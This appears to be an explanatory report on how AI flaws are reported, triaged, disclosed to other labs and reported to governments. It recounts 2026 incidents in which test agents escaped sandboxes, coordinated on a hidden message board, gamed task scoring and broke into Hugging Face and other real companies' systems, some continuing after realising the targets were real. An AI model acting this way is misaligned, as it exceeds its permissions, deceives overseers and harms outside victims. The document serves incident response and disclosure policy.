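Testing a safeguard means trying to get round it, which a company's terms of use may forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either if the researcher acts in good faith and reports the flaw responsibly. Without that promise, careful researchers who read the terms have the most reason to stop looking for flaws.

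The law also offers some protection. In the United States, for example, copyright exemptions allow limited research on protected systems. But a company can't promise immunity from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues point out that a researcher who finds that an image model can produce sexual abuse material involving children may commit a crime just by keeping or sending the evidence. Few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed gave any guidance on this, and only three allowed anonymous reports.

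Evaluators can put some pressure on companies that offer researchers no protection, because they can publish those companies' flaws without warning them first. The nonprofit Transluce normally warns a developer before publishing a serious security weakness. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows it to skip the warning if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.

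Models' own safeguards can also block investigators. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack on its systems with commercial frontier models, but their filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead used a model it could run on its own computers. Labs that want outsiders to investigate flaws should give trusted investigators a way past these filters before an emergency.

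### What a usable report contains

A report with only a screenshot and the words "your AI cancelled my booking" may be true but nearly useless, because the developer can't tell which version was running or what instructions the hotel had given it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and, because local laws differ, the location. Most of the forms the researchers surveyed asked only for the model's name.

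The table shows what the hotel could send instead.

| Part of the report | What the hotel writes |
|---|---|
| System and version | The model's name and version, used through an email assistant in Ireland |
| How to reproduce it | The guest's question, the hotel's instructions to the assistant, and the cancellation that followed |
| How often it happens | Twice in about 5,000 emails |
| Likely harm | Guests lose their rooms and may find out only when they arrive |
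| Other systems affected | The restaurant next door uses the same model for table bookings, but nobody has checked it |
| Whether the flaw is public | Not yet |

Developers and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that the information in the last row was critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the existing forms included a question about it.

Longer forms produce better reports but fewer of them. The surveyed forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE's database of attacks on AI. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts, requires six fields and offers up to 30. It starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third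 answer is yes, the tool doesn't accept the report and refers the reporter to the proper authorities. FLARE-AI can also send one report to several companies and databases.

FLARE-AI follows the group's 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* in accepting every kind of flaw, including behaviour that breaks only an unwritten policy. This avoids a weakness in the proposal by Cattell and colleagues, under which few reports would count as valid if a developer had promised little. However, somebody has to sort through more reports that lead to no action. Security researchers tried early versions of the tool on real flaws, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

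### Triage

Triage means deciding which reports to deal with first and who should handle them. A lab can do it in five steps: reproduce the flaw, estimate how often it happens and how much harm it does, look for a fix, ask which other models might have it, and name someone responsible for it.

To reproduce a flaw, the lab runs the reported input again on the same version of the model, with the same tools and instructions. It has to do this many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an investigation should also establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. If the lab can't reproduce the flaw, it should keep the report, since a second report may include the missing condition.

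The next step is to estimate how often the flaw occurs. Even a low error rate can mean many errors if a model is heavily used. Suppose the developer of the hotel's model replays 10,000 ordinary customer messages, and the model wrongly cancels a booking in three cases, an error rate of 0.03%. If businesses send the model 50 million such messages a day, it would wrongly cancel about 15,000 bookings a day.

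The developer can't be very confident in that figure, because it comes from only three failures. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 10,000 messages, or roughly 3,100 to 44,000 a day. If the developer tested 100,000 messages and found 30 failures, the interval would narrow to between 10,000 and 21,000 a day.

A test with no failures would not have been conclusive either. If the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, about one in 20 tests of this size will find no failures, and the developer will release a model that mistakenly cancels 15,000 bookings a day.

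Which messages the developer tests matters as much as how many. Suppose the developer had tested only questions about cancellation policies, which make up 2% of real messages, and the model handled everything else correctly. The estimate would then be 300 wrong cancellations a day instead of 15,000.

To estimate the harm, the developer also needs to know what happens after each mistake. If staff notice and reverse 90% of the 15,000 wrong cancellations, 1,500 customers a day still lose their bookings. At $150 each, the damage is $225,000 a day, with a range of $46,000 to $660,000 across the confidence interval. Even the lowest figure is high enough that the developer should act quickly rather than wait for a larger test.

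This kind of average works when the harm from each failure is limited. It works badly when a model breaks out of its test environment, because a single case is enough to justify stopping. A lab therefore needs a severity rating that can override a low frequency. In OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations, AI judges rated each problem from 0 to 7, and Sheahan found that more capable judges came closer to human experts' ratings. Judges like these could do the initial sorting of thousands of reports if people read the worst ones and a sample of those the judges dismissed.

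The developer then looks for a fix. Retraining the model to understand guests better could take weeks and might cause new mistakes. In the meantime, the developer can make the assistant ask "Do you want to cancel this booking?" before it cancels anything. The model will still misread some questions, but most mistakes will become near misses. The developer should still keep the case open, because the flaw may matter more in a product that doesn't ask for confirmation.

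Whether other models share the flaw depends on the cause. If the hotel's email software cuts off the end of each message, the problem is limited to that hotel's system. If the model itself confuses questions with requests, its older and newer versions may do so too, and so may competitors' models. The developer can check by running the same messages through each model. This takes thousands of messages per model, since a few hundred would probably not reveal the flaw at this failure rate.

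Finally, the lab assigns the flaw to one named person, sets a date for that person to report back, and gives them the authority to pause whatever is causing the harm. This step would have helped OpenAI most in the summer of 2026.

### When to give the developer a head start

An outsider who has confirmed a flaw must decide whether to tell the developer before telling the public. Under Transluce's policy, which took effect in August 2026, the answer depends on whether the flaw is a security vulnerability or a behavioural flaw.

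Transluce counts something as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific fix is feasible. This covers most traditional computer security problems and a small minority of weaknesses in AI safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is public, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

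Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice of behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception, manipulation and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would protect or harm the public.

The difference arises because an embargo helps only if someone can use the time to fix the flaw. The developer can close the gap in the hotel's attachment filter in a few days, and publishing sooner would mainly help people who want to cancel a competitor's bookings. But if a chatbot agrees with users' delusions, nobody may know how to stop it within 60 days. Publishing that flaw gives attackers little they can use and lets people choose a safer product, while keeping quiet would mostly protect the developer's sales.

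The boundary is not always this clear. Transluce lists sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural topic, but a detailed account of how a model helps with grooming could be useful to a predator. Under the policy, Transluce can leave out details that would do more harm than good. It can also withhold some of its test inputs, so that a developer can't pass the next test by blocking only the published examples.

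Deciding case by case means developers can't predict how much notice they will get. This is probably acceptable, because a fixed embargo on behavioural flaws would let a company delay news of problems it had no plan to fix.

Other evaluators will need disclosure policies of their own. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including that evaluators publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy. The standard can't guarantee that evaluators will always be free to follow their policies. Transluce, for example, makes an exception for confidentiality agreements it signs in return for special access, and promises only to keep to the spirit of its policy under those agreements. Evaluators with special access may therefore be less free than others to disclose what they find.

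### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Disclosure rules only help if someone at the lab recognises the flaw. People at OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August. The 13 May entry about unusual files comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

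| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, and sent the site unusual files | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left each other notes on an internal service | A team at OpenAI | Leaders of the July response remained unaware of the notes or their significance |
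| 27 June | Searched OpenAI's research network for ways to move through it | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal service, which they had controlled since 26 June | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
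| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool, then incident responders | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Accounts of the breach give different starting dates because they refer to different events. OpenAI starts the main sequence on 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and dates the break-in to 11–13 July. It gives 26 May as the earliest confirmed date on which agents wrote a file to an outside platform.

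In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send the site oddly formatted files, starting on 13 May. OpenAI had already described the use of a credential on 13 May, but researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further than that. If they are right, agents were sending files to Hugging Face 13 days before the first case OpenAI had confirmed.

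By the end of June, two groups at OpenAI had seen the agents using the internal service as a message board, and one had also seen them reach the internet. Yet the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or did not understand why it mattered. They treated the incident as a security problem and did much of what a security team should do. They removed exposed credentials and blocked the weak points, and on 6 July the company reported a vulnerability in the service to JFrog, which makes the software.

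In Transluce's terms, OpenAI dealt with the security vulnerability but missed the behavioural flaw. The agents still looked for ways out whenever they got stuck and still shared what they found. Once the tests resumed, they were back on the internet within about a day and had built a new message board.

The conditions that brought out this behaviour had been visible since May. Agents first left notes for one another because they needed files they couldn't reach. In July, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and counted 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports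 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could hide the cheating. OpenAI's scoring didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it did not know whose model had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and on 21 July it told the public, though California's AI law did not require it to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

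OpenAI later wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Straits Times paraphrased this as "should have", which is a stronger admission than the company made.

Whether an earlier response would have prevented the breach depends on which warning OpenAI had acted on. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the activity in May could have prevented it. But Mint reports that neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the May probing was part of the July attack. The better argument for acting in May is that stopping to fix training might have produced a model less inclined to break out. The main model behind the attack had trained while the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded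 agents for using their surroundings to cheat.

The case for acting in July is simpler. OpenAI restarted hacking tests on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The agents attacked Hugging Face during those tests. If OpenAI had kept the tests off until someone could explain why the agents had taken control of the service, the attack would not have happened that week.

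OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so their review did not cover the decisions made in May and June. An outside review of missed warnings should start with the first warning, because otherwise only the company judges its own slowest decisions.

Under its August plan, OpenAI is drawing up severity levels that will require staff to escalate certain behaviour, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must respond and who can pause a test or coordinate a warning to an affected company. Such a rule would have required the on-call staff who saw the message board on 27 June to pass the case on, even if they thought the test could continue.

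The plan still depends on OpenAI noticing what its agents do. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that when agents misused RubyGems, a public library of software packages, OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after an outside safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found the activity.

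## Telling other developers

Other developers can often do the most with news of a flaw, because they may have the same flaw without knowing it. They are also the lab's competitors, so the lab will be tempted to tell them late or not at all. In the summer of 2026, four labs learned that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests by the same supplier. The public heard about the break-ins in four separate announcements over seven weeks.

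### Why one lab's flaw is often another's

OpenAI has sometimes rewarded its models for cheating. Labs train their models in similar ways, so any other lab that rewards its models for completing tasks may have done the same. Researchers have also repeatedly found that inputs which get past one model's safeguards often work on other companies' models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that in distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy the abilities of a large "teacher" by training on its outputs. The student may also pick up the teacher's flaws, but it doesn't get the teacher's filters, because those run outside the model. A company that has secretly copied a rival's model therefore probably has some of the same flaws in its own, but is very unlikely to ask the rival about them.

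Many products run on the same model, so the model's developer can fix a flaw in the model for all of them. But if the flaw is in the hotel's email software, a rival software company may have made the same mistake. The model's developer can't fix that mistake, so somebody has to tell the rival about it.

Labs also share suppliers. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup with about 45 employees that tests the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal. If the environment isn't safe, every client's model gets the same instructions and could escape the same way.

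### The breaches in Irregular's tests

One of Irregular's tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers made up a company name without noticing that it matched a real website's domain. They gave the models the addresses of simulated targets inside the test network, but the environment also had a live internet connection. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real website. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so they were easy to miss.

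The table shows how the news spread. Most of the dates come from the companies' own statements, mainly Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a post by OpenAI (2026) on tests by outside partners. The date for Meta comes from a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), and the date for Google's confirmation comes from The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

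| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later found |
| May | Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face, in a separate incident |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic stops its hacking tests, searches old transcripts and finds its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
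| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about its models; Google also hears in late July |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public and encourages other labs to search their own records |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | Meta confirms that its model was involved |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini was involved, after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. The warning took eight days to reach OpenAI and would not have arrived if OpenAI had not gone public.

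Irregular describes all four labs' breaches as one issue that came from a single test scenario, which doesn't quite fit Anthropic's account of three scenarios. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose name had made it a target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

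In all of Anthropic's incidents, the models had an internet connection that they had been told they didn't have. A tester who read only Irregular's account might check that the names of the fictional companies in a test were unused, but leave the connection on.

### Why the labs acted separately

Google informed the authorities and the three companies that Gemini had hacked, but it gave two reasons for not telling the public. It told the Guardian that Gemini had not damaged the companies (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). It also said its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

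Whether Gemini did any damage matters much more to the companies whose systems it entered than to another lab, which mainly needs to know that a model with unexpected internet access guessed a real password and used it. The claim about safety checks is also generous. Gemini was right to stop when it realised the systems were real, but it was already inside them.

Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. No retrospective seems to have appeared. A lab can reasonably delay a full report until it has all the facts, but it can send other developers a two-line warning on the first day.

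Irregular was the only company that knew about all four labs. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether any other clients had the same problem. Google had known for more than a week by then. Irregular wrote in its mid-August account that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly. Google did not comment for another month, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that only three labs were involved.

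Irregular had two reasons to keep quiet. Its clients pay it and trust it with unreleased models, and a supplier that announces its clients' accidents will lose business. The mistake was also partly its own. A company with these reasons to stay silent shouldn't decide who gets to know.

Anthropic has the best argument for acting alone. It published three days after telling Irregular, which warned other labs and testers, including those with no connection to Irregular. A joint announcement has to wait for the slowest company. Google's confirmation came 50 days after Anthropic's post, and might not have come then without the Wall Street Journal.

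### What a shared notice would have changed

A shared notice at the end of July would probably not have led to an earlier fix, though it might have helped in other ways. Irregular had disabled the affected test and fixed the problem before Anthropic's post, and the four labs knew about it privately by then.

One benefit of telling other developers is that people would have understood what had happened. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that four labs losing control of four models suggests a problem with the models, whereas one badly configured test environment suggests a problem with a supplier. For seven weeks, the news looked like a series of separate escapes. Even in September, The Irish Times wrongly reported that Irregular was involved in the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had written in August that the two incidents were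 separate.

The supplier is only partly to blame, though. The open connection gave several models a chance to attack real systems, and their responses are evidence about the models. In all four runs against the company with the unlucky name, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic's newest research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion, and Google says Gemini did too.

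Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated incidents. Several companies' models had faced the same scenario, so the labs could have made a much better comparison by pooling their transcripts. They might have learned what makes a model stop, which every lab would like to know, so Google withheld good news as well as bad by staying silent.

Pooling also makes rare failures easier to find. Suppose a model breaks out once in every 10,000 runs, and each of four labs carefully checks 5,000 runs. Each lab has a 39% chance of finding a case, but together they have an 86% chance of finding at least one. If the lab that finds it tells the others, all four can fix the problem.

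A wider notice could also have reached other testers. On 25 July, the day after Anthropic had identified its three incidents, the UK AI Security Institute began the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and OpenAI's news about Hugging Face was already public, so it might have gone ahead anyway. But a direct warning that Claude models had recently attacked real companies would have been harder to ignore. Three months of headlines did not prevent another incident in October, when agents in a test involving another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

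A warning would have helped most in late May, when a team at OpenAI first saw that agents had reached the internet. If OpenAI had then advised other labs to check whether their test agents could do the same, Anthropic might have found its April breach almost two months earlier, since its search took only two days. But OpenAI couldn't have given that warning before its own leaders understood the problem.

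### Planning the warning

A lab should usually start with whoever can prevent the most harm, while telling as few people as possible. In this case that was Irregular, which could switch off the test for all its clients. Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and says it notified Irregular the following Monday. It had already stopped its own tests, but other labs' models could have been using the same environment over the weekend. A lab that finds a problem like this should phone the same day.

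The first warning can be short. "Models in this supplier's hacking tests may have had internet access since April. Please check your logs for outside connections" would have been enough for any of the other labs to start looking. It doesn't name the victims, explain how the model got in or reveal how good the model is at hacking. The sender can give details later to recipients who confirm they have the problem.

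Transcripts are the most useful evidence but the hardest to share, because they may contain a victim's passwords or reveal a lab's unreleased work. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on a framework for sharing such evidence. That seems right, because legal negotiations that start after a break-in will take longer than the investigation.

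The length of the embargo is harder to settle when several companies need to make repairs. Each wants enough time for its own, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of companies and the length of the wait. Suppose five companies know about a flaw, and each has a 1% chance per week of leaking it. The chance of a leak is 14% over three weeks and 36% over nine. If four companies finish in three weeks and the fifth needs nine, the four would accept a good deal of extra risk by waiting for the fifth.

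A long embargo can end early, as happened with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer processors. Google researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders started guessing the problem from their fixes. The companies published six days early. The largest companies had had about seven months to prepare, while many smaller ones learned of the flaws from the news.

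An AI lab that repairs a flaw early can similarly reveal it to others. If a model suddenly starts refusing a type of request, people who test models for fun will notice within days and try the same request on competitors' models. Labs should still let each other release a repair as soon as it is ready, because delaying it to keep the flaw secret leaves users exposed. They can agree not to advertise the change, and can sometimes include it in a larger update.

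They should also agree on what happens if the secret gets out. The simplest rule is that a leak ends the embargo for everyone and the coordinator immediately publishes a notice it has already written. A company that leaked on purpose should expect to hear about the next flaw later than the others. This delay would also leave the company's users unprotected for longer, so it makes more sense for a repeated offence than for one careless email.

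Whoever found the flaw can coordinate when only two companies are involved, but with more, it helps to have a coordinator with no product to protect. The coordinator keeps the list of recipients, asks each how long a repair will take, sets the publication date and decides whether to change it. In August, a coordinator with no stake in the answer could have asked Google why it needed more time.

### Ways to pass the warning on

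Direct contact is the fastest method if the two companies already know whom to call. It needs no membership or committee, and the sender can choose whom to tell. But the sender has to guess who is affected, and a message to a general support address may go unread for a week. Even established partners can be slow. The UK institute noticed unusual activity in its test on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for reporting incidents in outside tests.

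A more permanent arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary agreement to share information, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", which include hacking, help with weapons and acting autonomously. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped Anthropic and OpenAI brief researchers at other members about some of their publications on jailbreaks and misuse.

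The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving filters, tests and monitoring. These limits should make members more willing to share, because a rival isn't allowed to use a warning about a model's abilities to improve its own product. But they must be hard to enforce, since a researcher who has read how another lab's model does something can't forget it.

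The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The update reports that this work led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't give the number of warnings or an example of a repair, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their worst flaws.

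The Irregular case was a good opportunity to use the agreement. All four labs had signed it more than a year earlier, and it surely covers models that hack real companies on their own. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention the Forum in their accounts, and OpenAI says it learned of its incident, and of related ones at other labs, from Irregular. The labs may have used the agreement privately, but it did not lead to a joint public notice.

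A coordination centre would be open to more companies. Longpre and colleagues have argued for a central body that passes each flaw report to every developer it may concern. Companies could subscribe by model or by type of harm. The hotel's software supplier would ask for warnings about the one model it uses, while a lab might want every report on biological weapons, whatever the model. A finder would send one report, and the centre would check it, work out who needs it and run the embargo.

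Such a centre could have asked Irregular for a list of affected clients and told them all on the same day, without naming the others to any of them. It would also have had no reason to wait for Google before publishing. But it would hold a large collection of unrepaired flaws, making it a very attractive target for hackers, so it would need excellent security and should delete details it no longer needs. It would also need funding from sources other than the largest labs, or it would have the same conflict of interest as Irregular.

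Labs can also look for flaws in each other's models. In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when two or more conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed against their users.

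The results were mixed for both companies. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models except o3 had some problem with flattery. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at protecting their instructions but weaker than o3 against jailbreaks. They refused to answer up to 70% of OpenAI's factual questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

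A rival's tests are valuable because the people who wrote them have worried about different things. They are also a poor way to rank the companies, since each lab had built its tests around its own models. The models were already on sale, so the tests could improve only later versions. The companies would learn more by testing each other's models before release, but that would mean showing a competitor an unreleased product. Cross-testing also wouldn't have found Irregular's mistake, because the open connection was in the test environment.

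### Competition law and confidentiality

Competition law forbids companies to agree with their rivals to raise prices or restrict what they sell. Warning a rival about a flaw does neither, but the legal risk begins if the companies then discuss what to do about it. If four labs agreed to delay their next models until they had all repaired a flaw, this might be very good for safety, but a regulator could see it as competitors agreeing to hold back products.

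A lab can reduce this risk by sharing the facts about the flaw and leaving each recipient to decide alone how to respond. The message should leave out prices, customers and release dates. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Congress wrote the law for threats to computer systems, so it fits a report about stolen passwords much better than one about a model that flatters its users. Congress also made the law temporary, so a lab should check that it still applies.

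The Forum worked with its members' lawyers on legal protections and built its system to comply with antitrust law. It still lists legal ambiguity as an obstacle, along with fear of penalties and of losing ground to competitors. It also recommends that joining a sharing arrangement not accidentally trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This is sensible up to a point, because companies will share less if anything they say could start a legal process. But telling the Forum about an incident shouldn't release a company from any duty it already had.

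Contracts can prevent a warning even when the law allows it. A tester may have promised not to reveal anything it learns about a client's model, and such promises usually make no exception for a flaw that also affects other clients. Labs can write that exception into the contract in advance, for example by allowing the tester to warn anyone affected within 24 hours, without naming the client, and to publish the cause after a fixed period.

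Anthropic has already loosened one set of confidentiality terms in a related area. Under Project Glasswing, which began in spring 2026, it gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Mythos Preview to find and fix software weaknesses, under agreements that included confidentiality protections. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that about a month later, Anthropic let partners share their findings with one another, outside companies, governments and the public. Anthropic says the partners had asked for the protections and that it adapted them as the programme matured.

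Mythos had found these flaws in other people's software, such as operating systems and browsers, although ITPro's opening suggests that they were flaws in Mythos itself. The change is encouraging because it shows that a lab can rewrite a confidentiality clause within weeks when it hinders repairs. But the change was fairly easy for Anthropic, which had little to lose from news about bugs in other people's software. Letting partners publish flaws in Claude on the same terms would be a much better test of Anthropic's openness.

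### Distrust and developers outside the club

A lab that warns a rival about a flaw gives the rival information it could use to win customers, and the rival might also claim that its own product never had the problem. Some public announcements already include similar comparisons. In its account of its July incidents, Anthropic praises OpenAI for publishing, then lists ways in which its own incidents differed, including that Claude had used an open connection while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape. The comparison was accurate and useful to readers, but it also benefited Anthropic. A lab that expects to be compared this way may prefer not to disclose the next flaw it finds.

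Rules on permitted uses help a little. Repeated contact probably helps more, because engineers who have received three useful warnings from someone at another lab are likely to send one back. The Forum's small membership makes such trust easier to build, but it leaves out every other developer, including Mistral and all the Chinese companies. In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it still described this as future work.

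Smaller developers have been left out elsewhere too. In August 2026, the US government and leading AI companies agreed a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models, which the government did not publish. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that only a handful of companies took part and that the framework appears not to cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If warnings pass through the same small group, the developers with the fewest safety staff will be the last to hear about a flaw.

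Flaw reports are hardest to share with Chinese labs. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their technology, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief by the Washington think tank FDD. These companies are unlikely to want Chinese labs to join the Forum. A competitor could also learn from a detailed flaw report how a stronger model works.

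But people outside China rely on Chinese models too. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A flaw in that model that let attackers interfere with the analysis would have harmed an American company. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon is equally dangerous whichever country the model comes from.

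A lab can reasonably decide who should receive a message by what it contains. It should be willing to send anyone a warning that a common type of filter misses attachments. A transcript showing how an unreleased model planned a break-in should go to far fewer people. If an American lab can't contact a Chinese one directly for legal or political reasons, a neutral coordination centre could pass on the warning.

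Better relations between developers can't solve one problem with open-weight models, which is that the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. It can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants the flaw can keep the old one. An embargo still helps companies that host these models, since they can add filters or switch to the corrected version before the flaw becomes public, but it doesn't affect a copy on a criminal's own computer. If the flaw could help someone make a weapon, the finder should tell the developer and the main hosting companies, and publish that the weakness exists but never the method for exploiting it.

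## Reporting to governments

If someone tells them in time, governments can warn every hospital that runs a vulnerable piece of software, protect a power grid or prosecute a thief. A rival lab can repair its own models but can't do any of these things. By November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. New York has since passed a similar law.

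### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An event qualifies if it fits one of four descriptions:

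- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count.

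Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

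New York copied this definition almost word for word into its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but gave developers much less time to report. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), both state laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has told agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

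In the EU, the AI Act requires companies with the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
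- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

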